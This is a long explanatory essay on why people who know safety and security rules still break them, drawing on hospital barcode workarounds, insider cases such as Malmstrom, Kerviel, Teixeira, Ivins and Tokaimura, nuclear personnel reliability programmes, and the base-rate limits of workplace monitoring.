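The shift data also show the technician's manager that the same trained person can be noticeably more compliant at one hour than at another. The manager can account for this variation in the rota, though a test score does not capture it. If the technician's false alarm comes in the eleventh hour of a night shift, having a supervisor nearby at that hour might reduce the risk more than sending her on another course. It is unknown how much compliance with an interlock falls over a shift. It may fall less than compliance with hand cleaning, since an open guard is harder to overlook than a soap dispenser.

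### Workarounds that protect patients

One objection to all these figures is that some workarounds are good decisions. A nurse may give an urgent medicine without stopping to scan it, let an exhausted patient sleep, or keep a contaminated scanner out of other patients' rooms. Koppel and colleagues accept that workarounds can be beneficial, neutral or dangerous. If compliance is the only measure, a nurse who hunts for a working scanner during an emergency will score higher than a colleague who treats the patient. Likewise, a production worker may bypass a faulty sensor that is stopping a harmless process.

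The objection holds in some cases, but probably not most. A sleeping patient may explain some of the workarounds on the evening round. It's much harder to see why patients would benefit from fewer scans because their nurse has six patients instead of five. Carrying several patients' barcodes on a sleeve mainly saves the nurse time, and it removes the check that the right person is in the bed.

Workarounds also seem to be risky on average. In an earlier analysis of the same Dutch data, van der Veen and colleagues found that workarounds were associated with medication errors. This could partly be because hectic rounds cause both. Barcode scanning itself appears to be valuable, though. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Medication Errors Occurring with the Use of Bar-Code Administration Technology* (2008) cites studies finding that barcode systems can reduce medication errors by 65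 to 86 per cent. Koppel and colleagues, writing in the same year, thought that the reduction in errors at the bedside had not been clearly demonstrated. But they also reported that warnings at four hospitals apparently led staff to change their intended action 23,828 times in a year, or nearly four times per 1,000 scans.

That rate helps to explain why nurses might sincerely believe that skipping a scan does no harm. If four scans in 1,000 produce a warning, a nurse who skips 100 scans has about a 67 per cent chance of missing no warnings. Even if she does miss one, the patient may not be harmed, or she may never learn that she caused the harm. Her experience will usually make the workaround seem safe, just as 175 uneventful takeoffs would have made the control check seem unnecessary to the Bedford crew.

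Staff can usually handle an emergency without a secret workaround. Hospital barcode systems let a nurse give medicine at once and record the reason for the override, and an industrial plant can issue a permit for bypassing an interlock. Someone can then review the reason and fix whatever caused the problem. This works only if staff give honest reasons, which they are less likely to do if managers treat every override as misconduct.

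When the safeguard itself is the problem, teaching people to respect it may achieve little. Koppel and colleagues say training helped staff use the equipment more efficiently, but they doubt that repeating the rules would reduce workarounds. They argue that following a policy should nearly always be easier than getting round it. A newer review, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, still lists unreadable barcodes, poor connections and distractions among the obstacles. Better design can also protect people from a crew that has stopped following the rules. If the Gulfstream's interlock had held the throttle at 6 degrees as intended, the aircraft would hardly have accelerated, and the pilots would most likely have found the gust lock before they reached a dangerous speed.

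## Cases of insiders who broke rules they knew

The Bedford investigators could tell a habit from a one-time lapse because the jet's recorder had stored data from 175 earlier takeoffs. Inquiries into insiders seldom have such a record, because they usually start from a leak, a loss or a death and work back to the people who caused it.

If one technician gets full marks on the safety rules and then runs the vessel with the guard open and no permit, that case disproves the claim that people who know a rule always follow it. A case can also show, step by step, how a violation happened and which control might have stopped it. But cases can't show how often people break rules they know, because nobody investigates the thousands who knew the same rules and followed them. Five knowledgeable offenders would look the same whether one in ten of their colleagues broke the rules or one in 100,000. Investigators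 also know the outcome, so a warning looks clearer in their report than it did to a busy supervisor at the time.

### Missile officers who shared test answers

In 2013 the officers who operated America's land-based nuclear missiles took a monthly proficiency test. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but they felt they had to score 100. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said in the *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (U.S. Air Force, 2014) that scores were in some cases the only difference between officers who were promoted and those who were not.

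At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, whose wing looks after 150 missiles, some officers with access to launch equipment and classified documents texted test answers to one another. Investigators substantiated cases involving 79 officers. According to Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired*, 71 of them had sent or received test material, three had asked for it without getting it, and five had known about the cheating and had not reported it. Four officers were at the centre of the ring.

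The officers broke a rule meant to protect the test rather than the missiles, though one message included a photograph of a classified answer, which was more serious. The Air Force said the cheating never put the safety or security of the nuclear force at risk, and nothing in the case suggests that the officers would have broken the rules for handling the weapons.

The cheating at Malmstrom may have begun as early as November 2011. Dozens of officers knew about it, but the authorities discovered it only by accident. The Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership* reports that military investigators were looking into drug use by two officers at a base in California. Those officers' phones led the investigators to others elsewhere, and they then found test material on phones at Malmstrom. Lowther (2015), who had served on a team investigating morale in the missile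 force, describes the same sequence in *A year later*.

Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the missile force, said none of the officers who cheated needed the answers to pass. A retest of nearly the whole force gives this some support. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* reports that 95.6 per cent of 472 officers passed, in line with past averages. The result is weak evidence about those who cheated, because they were a minority of the force and some may not have taken the retest.

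Perfect scores mattered a great deal, but even officers who knew the material would have found them hard to earn honestly every time. Suppose a test has 30 questions and a very good officer answers each one correctly 99.5 per cent of the time. She will almost never score below 90 per cent, and her chance of a perfect score is 0.995³⁰, or about 86 per cent. Her chance of twelve perfect scores in a year is 0.995³⁶⁰, or about 16 per cent.

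Suppose 80 of 100 officers are honest and as good as she is, while the other 20 share answers and never miss a question. About 13 of the honest officers will finish the year with a perfect record, and so will all 20 cheats. A commander who promotes from the perfect scorers will pick a cheat about 60 per cent of the time. The numbers are invented, but they show how demanding perfection can make high scores a sign of rule-breaking.

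Senior officers were partly to blame. According to the investigation report, as quoted in the Observer-Reporter, leaders pressed for high scores while tacitly condoning efforts to "take care of" crew members who might fall short. The report concluded that this "blurs the line between acceptable help and unacceptable cheating". Officers could then excuse cheating as looking after a colleague.

The wing commander resigned, and the Air Force removed nine other leaders for poor oversight, though none of them had taken part in the cheating. It also promised to put less weight on perfect classroom scores and more on how crews perform in the field. A reporter asked Wilson how he could be sure that officers at other bases hadn't cheated. He replied that he had asked every crew member to disclose anything that might disqualify them, and that the evidence had not led beyond Malmstrom. His answer offers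 limited reassurance because it relies partly on cheats reporting themselves.

Practical tests can fail in the same way. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes mock attacks on Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. Managers at the guard company told guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings would be attacked, and replaced weaker guards with better ones for the day. Several participants said that defenders had also disabled the sensors that would have recorded them as shot. The guard force received "outstanding" ratings and $2.2 million in bonuses. An employer who watches the technician rehearse a false alarm will learn little if the technician knows the date in advance and her bonus depends on the result.

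### Jérôme Kerviel

Kerviel joined the French bank Société Générale in 2000. He spent his first years in the offices that process and check trades, and became a trader in 2005. The inquiries into his case did not depend on any test of his knowledge. He had learned the controls by working with them, which probably taught him more than a course would have, including which checks came late and what explanations the checkers would accept.

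Jérôme Kerviel's job at Société Générale was to exploit small price differences by buying one investment and selling a similar one, so that gains on one side roughly cancelled losses on the other. His whole desk was supposed to keep its overall exposure below €125 million, but by January 2008 he had bet about €50 billion on the direction of European share prices.

The bank mainly watched the net position, the difference between trades in one direction and trades in the other. Kerviel entered fictitious trades that appeared to offset his real ones, so the net position stayed small. He chose fictitious trades that didn't need immediate confirmation, and cancelled or replaced them before anyone confirmed them.

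The bank's internal inspectors later counted about 75 alerts that could have exposed him. Eurex, the exchange where he did much of his trading, had also sent the bank written questions in late 2007. Staff who asked him about oddities got technical-sounding answers and generally let the matter drop. The inspectors found that these staff had mostly followed their procedures, which did not require them to verify his answers. Their compliance did not protect the bank, and a test of those procedures would not have revealed this omission.

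In January 2008, staff who calculated credit risk at Société Générale noticed an unusually large exposure to one trading partner. Jérôme Kerviel, the trader responsible, changed his account of the trade, but the firm he then named did not recognise it. The bank sold his positions in a falling market and lost €4.9 billion. The French banking regulator fined the bank €4 million for weak controls, and the bank introduced closer checks on cancelled trades and on gross positions (the total before offsetting).

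A court convicted Kerviel in 2010. He has always said that his superiors knew about his trading and ignored it while he was making money. The courts did not accept this as a defence, but in 2016 an appeal court cut the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million because the bank's failings had contributed to the loss.

The controls flagged the trader dozens of times, and his experience in processing seems to have helped him most when he had to explain himself. This differs a little from the usual account, in which an expert slipped past the controls. A trader without that experience might have attempted the same scheme and failed to answer the first question. One case can't settle that, though, especially when the questioners were so easily satisfied.

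Bunn and Sagan give a clearer example of an insider who used his knowledge of the controls. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI analyst, spied for Moscow while working in the part of the bureau that hunted spies. He searched the FBI's internal database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. When he felt in danger, he changed how he contacted the Russians, and he avoided job moves that would have required a lie-detector test.

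### Jack Teixeira

Teixeira was a young airman who maintained computer systems at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts. He had held a top-secret clearance since 2021, and the paperwork suggests he knew the rules unusually well. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Motion in Support of Pretrial Detention* (2023) lists several agreements he had signed. In one, he promised never to divulge "anything marked as SCI" to an unauthorised person without written permission. SCI, or sensitive compartmented information, is intelligence with extra restrictions on who may see it. Some agreements also warned him that unauthorised disclosure could be a crime.

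Around February 2022 he began opening hundreds of classified documents that had nothing to do with his job. On 3 March he completed an online course on unauthorised disclosure that took about an hour. He later shared what he had read with members of an internet chat group.

The timing of Teixeira's course is more informative than the signatures. He took it just after he started looking at documents he did not need, and it did not stop him. The course may well have deterred others, who were therefore never indicted, but his certificate, dated March 2022, was no evidence that he was following the rules.

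Systems staff need wide access to keep a classified network running, and on this network he could read intelligence as well as maintain the equipment that carried it. He was supposed to open only what he needed for his work, but the computers did not enforce that rule, so he was trusted to follow it. He often worked at night with few people around.

Even so, the Air Force Inspector General (2023) found that his superiors had seen his behaviour and warned him months before the leaks became known. In September 2022 someone saw him take notes on classified intelligence and put them in his pocket, and his superiors told him to stop taking notes. In October they told him to stop digging into intelligence material. In January 2023 a colleague saw him reading it again. Some of those who knew did not tell security officials everything, partly because they feared an overreaction.

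Teixeira had signed papers describing a severe penalty, but when his superiors caught him breaking lesser rules, they warned him and he kept his access. He may have concluded that the real risk was small. This is a guess about his thinking, but it fits deterrence theory and would explain why he carried on despite knowing the penalty.

Jack Teixeira understood what he was doing. In March 2023 he told his online audience that he had enjoyed sharing "something that very few people in fact, get to see". The following month, as the leak became public, he told another user to "delete all messages". Both quotations come from prosecutors who wanted to keep him in custody and chose the most damaging ones. But he later pleaded guilty to six counts of wilfully keeping and transmitting secret information, and was sentenced to 15 years in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Air National Guardsman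 Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*).

Jack Teixeira's case continued with a court-martial in 2025. PBS News' *Pentagon secrets leaker Jack Teixeira pleads guilty to obstructing justice* reports that he admitted destroying a phone, a hard drive and an iPad with a hammer. Military prosecutors dropped a charge of disobeying orders as part of the plea agreement.

The Air National Guard also disciplined 15 people in his unit, from sergeants to colonels, for what they had failed to do, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). It relieved the wing commander of his post, and the Air Force gave the intelligence group's mission to other units. Like the managers at Malmstrom, the people disciplined had not committed the offence themselves.

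### Bruce Ivins

In autumn 2001 someone posted at least five letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and at least 17 others became ill. The FBI eventually concluded that Ivins, a senior scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had sent them.

No court tested that conclusion, because Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. The FBI's scientific evidence linked the spores in the letters to a flask in his care, but a committee of the US National Academies reported in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. Some of his colleagues doubted that he could have prepared the spores unnoticed. The prosecution's case relied heavily on circumstantial evidence, such as his late hours alone in the laboratory. Any lesson from the case therefore depends on the FBI being right.

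If Bruce Ivins sent the 2001 anthrax letters, few people have known the relevant rules better. He had worked with anthrax for about two decades and had helped to develop a vaccine against it. His job gave him access to spores and the skill to grow more. Stock-taking is a weak control against a scientist with that skill, because he can take a tiny sample, grow as much as he wants from it and leave the flask looking untouched. The laboratory also let him work alone, so security depended heavily on his character and state of mind.

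Before the attacks, Ivins had emailed a colleague about his paranoid thoughts and had received psychiatric treatment. A panel of psychiatrists that reviewed his records concluded in 2011 that the Army could have barred him from the work if it had looked into his history properly. The panel made that judgement in hindsight, and many people with similar records never hurt anyone. The government later tightened its checks on people who handle the most dangerous pathogens, using a reliability programme like those at nuclear facilities.

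Bunn and Sagan use Ivins to argue that an insider can do terrible harm without wanting to. They accept that he probably sent the letters, but think he may have meant to revive interest in the anthrax threat, and so in his own work, rather than to kill anyone. They point out that he could have killed far more people if he had tried. They concede that his judgement was so bad that the case comes close to the IAEA's definition of a malicious act.

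Posting the letters would have been a violation whatever Ivins's motive, but the motive would matter to an employer. Although the letters praised Allah, Ivins had no sympathy with terrorists, so checks for such sympathy would have found nothing.

### Tokaimura

On 30 September 1999, three workers at a uranium-processing plant in Tokaimura, Japan, were preparing fuel for an experimental reactor. They knew how to dissolve and mix the uranium but had little or no training in criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. Criticality depends on the amount and concentration of fissile material and the shape of its container. The plant made this kind of fuel only occasionally, and its owner, JCO, had not set up proper training for the task.

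The workers could reach every vessel they needed, and they moved the solution by hand. Two safeguards, a limit of 2.4 kg of uranium per batch and the shape of the equipment, should have kept the solution from going critical. A tall, narrow column lets so many neutrons escape that a chain reaction cannot keep going.

JCO itself had weakened the second safeguard. The regulator had approved a procedure that used a dissolving tank, but for several years the company had told its workers to dissolve the uranium in steel buckets, which was quicker. It had written this method into its own manual without asking the regulator. In 1999 the workers also skipped the narrow column to save time and poured the solution into a wide precipitation tank, which had a convenient opening and was easier to stir. An employee qualified in handling nuclear fuel had told the workers' supervisor that this was all right.

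The workers poured about 16.6 kg of uranium into the tank, roughly seven times the limit. During the last pour they saw a blue flash, and radiation alarms went off. The chain reaction continued on and off for about 20 hours, until other staff drained the surrounding water, which was reflecting neutrons back into the tank. Two of the three workers died of radiation sickness.

The government withdrew JCO's licence, and a court convicted the company and six of its staff. Japan also passed a law on nuclear emergencies, introduced regular inspections of plants like JCO's, and required them to train their workers.

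This is the only one of the five cases in which better teaching would very likely have prevented the harm. The shortcut only saved the workers time, and they are unlikely to have stood beside the tank if they had understood how dangerous it was. They departed from the procedure deliberately but were wrong about the danger, which Reason would call mistaken circumvention, as he did with the Chernobyl crew.

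The content of the teaching matters, though. Workers could have scored well on a test of JCO's manual by knowing the bucket method, which was itself a violation. A worker could also have memorised the 2.4 kg limit and still thought it concerned paperwork or product quality. The three men did not know the reason for the limit. The technician's manager could check for the same gap by asking her both whether the rules allow her to run the vessel with the guard open and what might go wrong if she did.

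Even if the three workers had known more, the company would still have rewritten its procedures without permission. Formal training does not guarantee that someone will recognize a danger either, since the qualified man who approved the plan had passed an examination on the subject and still missed the danger.

### Why organisations miss insiders

Bunn and Sagan, two American scholars of nuclear security, wrote their guide for managers of nuclear facilities. It draws on a 2011 workshop and cases from intelligence agencies, armies, banks and the bodyguards of political leaders. Each of its ten lessons warns against an assumption. The table lists the lessons alongside the five cases.

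| Bunn and Sagan's warning | What the five cases add |
|---|---|
| Serious insider problems can happen in your organisation too | The missile force and the biodefence laboratory both saw their staff as a trusted elite |
| Background checks will not solve the problem | Teixeira passed his; Ivins also kept his access, if the FBI was right about him |
| Staff may ignore or misread warning signs | Strong support from Teixeira and Kerviel |
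| Insiders can act together | The missile officers did, but only to share answers |
| No single protection is enough | Société Générale relied too heavily on the net position |
| Culture and disgruntlement matter | Strong support on culture, little on disgruntlement |
| Insiders know the security measures and ways round them | Kerviel fits well |
| Staff do not always follow security rules | True of all five, but inquiries pick such cases |
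| Insiders can do harm without malice | Tokaimura is the clearest example |
| Prepare to limit the damage as well as to prevent it | At Tokaimura the reaction lasted about 20 hours |

The warning about missed signs has the best support. Teixeira's superiors and Kerviel's checkers had enough information, but they had reasons not to pursue it. A quiet word or a plausible answer spared everyone the trouble that a formal report would cause.

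Bunn and Sagan found the same incentives in the much worse case of Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. He had told colleagues for years that he approved of suicide bombing, but his superiors wrote him good reviews. Removing an officer required a long and awkward procedure, the Army was short of psychiatrists, and Hasan was about to move to another base. Staff used the phrase "packaged for export" for writing good reviews to move a weak colleague elsewhere.

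They also cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97 per cent of the insiders had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. That figure supports the view that organisations ignore warnings, but we cannot tell whether the warnings were useful without knowing how many employees worried a colleague and never sabotaged anything. Managers hesitate to report every odd remark partly because doing so might catch the next Hasan but also wreck the careers of many harmless people.

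The same study found that 92 per cent of the attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal or a demotion. None of the five cases fits this pattern well. Kerviel wanted to succeed at the bank, Teixeira to impress his friends online, and the workers at Tokaimura to finish the job. Morale in the missile force was poor, but the officers cheated to advance their careers, not to damage the force. Grievance may be typical of saboteurs but not of insiders who break rules in general, though five cases are too few to tell.

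The cases give less support to the warning about conspiracies, although it may be the most important one for controls that need two people. Bunn and Sagan report that groups of insiders committed about 10 per cent of the crimes in one database. Insiders may also be forced to collude. In 2004 robbers in Northern Ireland took two bank managers' families hostage and forced the managers to help empty a vault that needed both men to open it. Neither the managers' knowledge of the rules nor their honesty affected what they did. The missile officers' case is much milder, but it shows that dozens of vetted people can share a secret about breaking a rule for as long as two years.

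In their guide, Bunn and Sagan claim that staff bend rules that compete with deadlines, output or friendship, though they say explicitly that nuclear power plants do not routinely break their security rules. They also claim that pointless rules make people cynical about the rest, and they quote an estimate by the security researcher Roger Johnston that at least 30 per cent of the security rules in any large organisation are useless or harmful. Johnston offers the figure more as a maxim than a measurement, but the advice to look for such rules and abolish them is sound. Abolishing them would also help staff see which of the remaining rules matter.

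Sometimes the people in charge make the exception themselves. In the mid-2000s, Bunn visited a Russian institute that stored weapons-grade uranium or plutonium behind two radiation detectors, a sensitive American one and a less sensitive Russian one. Every Thursday, the building next door released enough radiation to set off the American detector, so the staff turned it off that day. Anyone who worked there could have learned which day to attempt a theft. Retraining the staff on the detectors' purpose would not have closed this gap, but shielding the American detector or posting a guard on Thursdays might have.

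## How institutions vet and watch people with privileged access

Most of the insiders in those cases knew the rules they broke, so another written test would not have identified them. Institutions that hold the most dangerous materials also try to judge the person, by checking a candidate's past, health and finances before granting access and continuing to check for as long as the person has it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program*, the US Department of Energy's rules for people who work with nuclear weapons, defines reliability as the "ability to adhere to security and safety rules and regulations". This definition is very close to compliance, but people don't have to pass a test on the rules to join the programme.

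### The Human Reliability Program

The programme covers Department of Energy staff and contractors whose jobs give them access to nuclear explosives, or to plutonium or highly enriched uranium in the quantities that need the strictest protection. It also covers people who guard or transport these materials, and people who know the weak points in transport security. Managers can nominate other jobs in which one person could do similar harm. Before nominating a job, a manager must check whether tighter controls would remove the need to include it, and introduce them if feasible.

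A candidate needs a Q clearance, the department's highest security clearance. She also attends an introductory course, takes drug and alcohol tests, and signs forms that let the programme's staff share information about her. She cannot join if she has used a hallucinogen in the past five years.

Four reviews follow, and the department repeats them at least once every 12 months. Her supervisor assesses her from personal knowledge, using a list of warning signs that includes debt, stress, deceit, hostility and breaking safety or security procedures. A doctor examines her. A psychologist interviews her every year and gives her a psychological test on entry and every third year. Both must first receive a written analysis of her job. A programme official weighs these findings and the results of random drug and alcohol tests, and a security specialist checks her personnel file. Some positions also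 require a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a lie-detector test. The department must decide against her if any doubt remains.

Between reviews, she must report any condition that needs medication or treatment, and any worrying behaviour by colleagues in the programme. After five consecutive days of sick leave, she must see one of the programme's doctors or psychologists in person before resuming normal duties.

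Suppose her supervisor notices that she has twice skipped a tool check and seems exhausted. If he reasonably believes she is unreliable, he must take her off programme duties immediately, bar her from the areas that hold the material, even with an escort, and tell the programme's management within 24 hours. The removal is a precaution and is not in itself a reason to cut her pay. Management may reinstate her, keep her off the work until she meets a condition, such as completing treatment, or start the process of revoking her certification.

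If the site's senior manager revokes it, she has 20 working days to ask for reconsideration or for a hearing before an administrative judge. At the hearing, she must show that the decision was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify taking her back. The judge will not consider evidence that she has recovered since the decision.

The yearly instruction explains the programme's aims and how to recognise and report worrying changes in oneself and others. Staff with nuclear explosive duties also receive a detailed explanation of the safety requirements. The federal rules require this instruction but not a test of what people have learned, though individual sites may well give one. The supervisor's review comes closest to measuring compliance, but it has the usual weaknesses of a supervisor's rating.

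### Unescorted access at nuclear power plants

A different agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), regulates commercial reactors. After the attacks of September 2001, it tightened control over who could enter plants and move around inside them, according to the NRC's *Access Authorization*. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* now applies to anyone who enters a plant's protected areas without an escort. It also applies to anyone who could affect safety or security by computer, even from outside the plant, and to the officials who decide whom to admit.

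Each plant needs "high assurance" that people with privileged access are trustworthy and reliable. Investigators confirm an applicant's identity, check her criminal and credit records, contact references outside her family, and ask about her work over the past three years. She also takes a standard psychological test. A psychologist or psychiatrist interviews her if her scores cross preset thresholds or if her job is critical to safety or security.

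Once a worker has access, her colleagues help to watch her under a system called behavioural observation, which requires everyone in the programme to report conduct that might endanger the plant. She must also report her own arrests and most other legal proceedings, and an official must reconsider her access the day he receives the report. A supervisor reviews her every year, and interviews her if he has not had enough contact with her to form an opinion.

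Plants repeat the criminal and credit checks every five years, or every three for critical jobs such as reactor operators, armed guards and network administrators. People in those critical jobs also have a new psychological assessment every five years. If a required check is overdue, the plant must withdraw the person's access until the check is complete. For the most sensitive parts of the plant, a manager has to confirm at least every 31 days that each person on the access list still needs to go there.

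Before getting access under this programme, each worker must pass a comprehensive exam on recognising behaviour that could endanger the plant, and anyone who fails must retrain and resit it. In later years, workers can either take a refresher course or pass the exam again. But the exam concerns other people's conduct, and a worker could get full marks and still decide not to report a friend. The NRC's separate fitness-for-duty rules, which cover drugs, alcohol and fatigue, require a score of at least 80 per cent on an exam about those policies, and its licensing rules require reactor operators to take written and practical exams.

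| What the programme examines | Human Reliability Program | Reactor access |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Yearly instruction, with no test required | Exam before access, then a yearly refresher or exam |
| Past conduct | Security clearance and yearly file review | Employment, credit and criminal records, and references |
| Mental health | Yearly interview, with a test every third year | Test before access, repeated every five years for critical jobs |
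| Present conduct | Supervisor's yearly review and colleagues' reports | Supervisor's yearly review and colleagues' reports |
| Drug and alcohol use | Random tests at least once a year | Random tests under the fitness-for-duty rules |

### Proposed changes and pathogen laboratories

Both programmes faced changes in 2026. Under the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule issued in May, the Human Reliability Program would have expired after five years unless the department extended it. Many other affected regulations would have had only one year, but the department considered this one important for protecting its staff, facilities and materials. After objections during the comment period, the department withdrew the rule on 9 July, four days before it was due to take effect, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026).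 The department had also issued an identical proposal through the slower standard procedure, and that proposal could still lead to expiry dates.

In June, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed a lower rate of random drug testing for most plant staff, but not for those with critical safety or security functions. It would also change how often staff take fitness-for-duty refresher training and amend the access authorisation rules. The commission expects the whole package to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, and says it would still provide reasonable assurance of safety. The proposal is probably not final yet. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes the commission calling a different rule its first major change to reactor regulations since the presidential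 order that prompted both.

Moltzen (2026), in *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations*, reports that 1,174 workers at American nuclear plants failed drug or alcohol tests in 2025, the most in five years, and that plants caught others trying to cheat. Without the number of people tested, this rise gives opponents of less frequent testing little support. The cheating is more relevant to whether knowing the rules predicts compliance, because someone who tries to fool a drug test must know the rule and probably knows she has broken it.

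Under the US federal select agent regulations, the FBI first screens everyone who will have access to dangerous pathogens in a laboratory for legal disqualifications, such as a serious criminal conviction or unlawful drug use. For the most dangerous group of pathogens, which includes anthrax and Ebola, the laboratory must also assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep assessing it afterwards, partly through reports from staff about themselves and their colleagues. The government added this second check in 2012, after the anthrax letters that it attributed to Ivins. The regulations leave much of the content of the assessment to the laboratory. They also require the laboratory to record how it checked that staff understood their training, for example with a written test.

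### How computer monitoring works

A supervisor cannot easily see what an administrator does at a keyboard, so many organisations record it automatically. A typical system logs when and where people sign in, which files they open, copy or print, what they send outside the organisation, and whether they plug in a storage device. For administrators, it should also log the commands they run and the changes they make to accounts or permissions. Door-badge records also help, because a log-in from someone's desk is suspicious if that person has already left the building.

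Gardner and colleagues, whose guide draws on more than 3,000 insider cases, recommend monitoring privileged users strictly, combining several data sources and setting a baseline of normal behaviour. Their cases involve only people whom a court convicted or found liable, so they cannot show how often honest staff behave the same way.

A baseline is a statistical description of what a person or group usually does. Suppose an administrator has opened an average of 40 files a night over the past three months, with a standard deviation of 10. If she opens 75 tonight, she is 3.5 standard deviations above her average, and a system with a threshold of 3 raises an alert. The software may also compare her with others in the same job, so that it does not flag the whole team when everyone is installing an update.

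Even a strict threshold produces many false alarms. If honest behaviour followed a bell curve, about 0.135 per cent of shifts would exceed the threshold by chance. An organisation with 5,000 staff who each work 220 shifts a year would get about 1,500 false alerts a year from this measure alone. Real work is more irregular than a bell curve, so the number would probably be higher.

A baseline also treats whatever people usually do as normal. An insider who copies a few more files each month gradually raises her own average. Someone who has broken a rule on every shift for years triggers no alert, and comparing her with her colleagues does not help if they break it too. Software that monitored the Bedford pilots this way might have flagged one of the rare occasions when they did the full control check. To find routine violations, an employer has to compare what people do with what the rule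 requires.

An alert usually goes first to a security analyst, who looks for an innocent explanation, such as a repair ticket or an on-call shift. If the analyst finds none, he should pass the alert to people who know more about the employee. Gardner and colleagues want managers, personnel staff and lawyers to help manage insider risk alongside technical staff. Personnel staff might know, for example, that an administrator has just changed jobs or resigned. Employees should not review alerts about themselves, which is harder to arrange when administrators run the monitoring system.

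### Why most flags fall on honest staff

Suppose an employer has 5,000 staff, of whom 5 are malicious. Its monitoring system flags 80 per cent of malicious staff and 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 4 of the 5 malicious people and about 50 of the 4,995 honest ones. Only 4 of the 54 people flagged, or about 7 per cent, are malicious.

Let p be the share of staff who are malicious (the base rate), s the share of malicious staff that the system flags, and f the share of honest staff that it flags. Then

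Share of flagged staff who are malicious = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

The system is useful, because someone it flags is about 74 times as likely to be malicious as an employee chosen at random. But that person is still probably innocent, since honest staff outnumber malicious staff by 999 to 1. Catching all five malicious employees would barely change this, because the system would still flag about 50 honest people, and only 9 per cent of those flagged would be malicious. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent instead would raise the share to 44 per cent.

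For the most serious offences, the base rate is much lower than in this example. Courts have convicted just over 200 Americans of spying since the Second World War, while more than 20 million people have held security clearances. That is about 1 in 100,000, although counting uncaught spies would raise the rate. At 1 in 100,000, the same system would flag about 1,250 innocent people for every spy.

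False alarms also accumulate. If the system wrongly flags a random 1 per cent of honest staff each month, about 11 per cent will be flagged at least once within a year, or nearly 570 people in a workforce of 5,000.

The polygraph tests that some Human Reliability Program staff take have the same problem. The US National Research Council (2003), in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, considered a group of 10,000 employees that included 10 spies. On generous assumptions about the test's accuracy, catching 8 of the spies would also mean failing about 1,600 innocent people. Failing only people with more extreme results would reduce that number to about 40, but then 8 of the 10 spies would pass.

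An employer should therefore treat a flag as a reason to look further. The first step should take little effort, be private and be easy to undo, such as checking whether someone assigned the administrator the work. Suppose this check clears 45 of the 50 honest people and wrongly clears 1 of the 4 malicious ones. Interviews are then much better justified, because 3 of the 8 people left are malicious. A second check helps this much only if it uses different information. For example, a new project that makes the administrator open unfamiliar files will probably also make her print more, so a printing alert would add little.

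How much an employer should do about a 7 per cent chance depends on the possible harm. Suspending 54 people to stop four of them copying a customer list would be hard to justify, but moving 54 people off work with nuclear explosives for a few days might be reasonable if they kept their pay and had no mark on their records. Either action would miss the one malicious person who was not flagged.

Flags are much more likely to be correct for ordinary rule-breaking. If 1,000 of the 5,000 staff take a particular shortcut, a system with the same error rates will flag 800 of them and 40 others, so 95 per cent of its flags will be correct. Monitoring is therefore better for reducing common violations than for finding a rare saboteur.

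### What watching does to ordinary violations

Hospital staff can often open the records of patients they are not treating, and some do so out of curiosity. In *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access to Protected Health Information* (2022), Jiang, Culbertson and Bai studied 444 employees of a large American medical centre whom monitoring software had flagged for doing this for the first time. The hospital emailed a warning to 219 of them and sent nothing to the other 225. Four of the warned employees (2 per cent) did it again, compared with 90 of the others (40 per cent).

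American hospitals have to train staff in patient privacy, so most of these employees probably knew not to look up a neighbour. The email may have corrected a few misunderstandings, perhaps among staff who thought they could look up a relative. But, as deterrence theory predicts, the most important thing employees learned was probably that someone was checking.

The phishing advice described earlier had a much smaller effect, probably because a nurse can choose to stop opening her neighbour's file but may fall for another fake email however hard she tries.

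The journal classes the privacy trial as non-randomised, so the two groups may have differed before the warning. Culbertson ran a company that sold this kind of monitoring software. The trial used the same monitoring to measure its outcome, and it could have missed anyone who responded to the warning by borrowing a colleague's log-in. But the gap between 2 and 40 per cent is too large for modest differences between the groups to explain.

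Being watched can also change behavior only near the observer. For *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (2014), Srigley and colleagues used sensors to record every use of soap and hand-rub dispensers on two hospital units for eight months, and tracked the auditors who came to observe hand cleaning. Staff used each dispenser within sight of an auditor 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times for those out of sight at the same moment. In the few minutes before an auditor arrived, the rate was 1.50. Use did not change significantly inside patients' rooms.

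Staff would not have learned a hand-cleaning rule in five minutes, so the increase must come from attention or willingness. The increase also suggests that audits can badly overstate everyday compliance. The sensors counted how often staff used the dispensers, not how often they should have cleaned their hands. If the number of times they should have done so stayed the same, 80 per cent compliance recorded by an auditor would correspond to about 32 per cent when no auditor was there.

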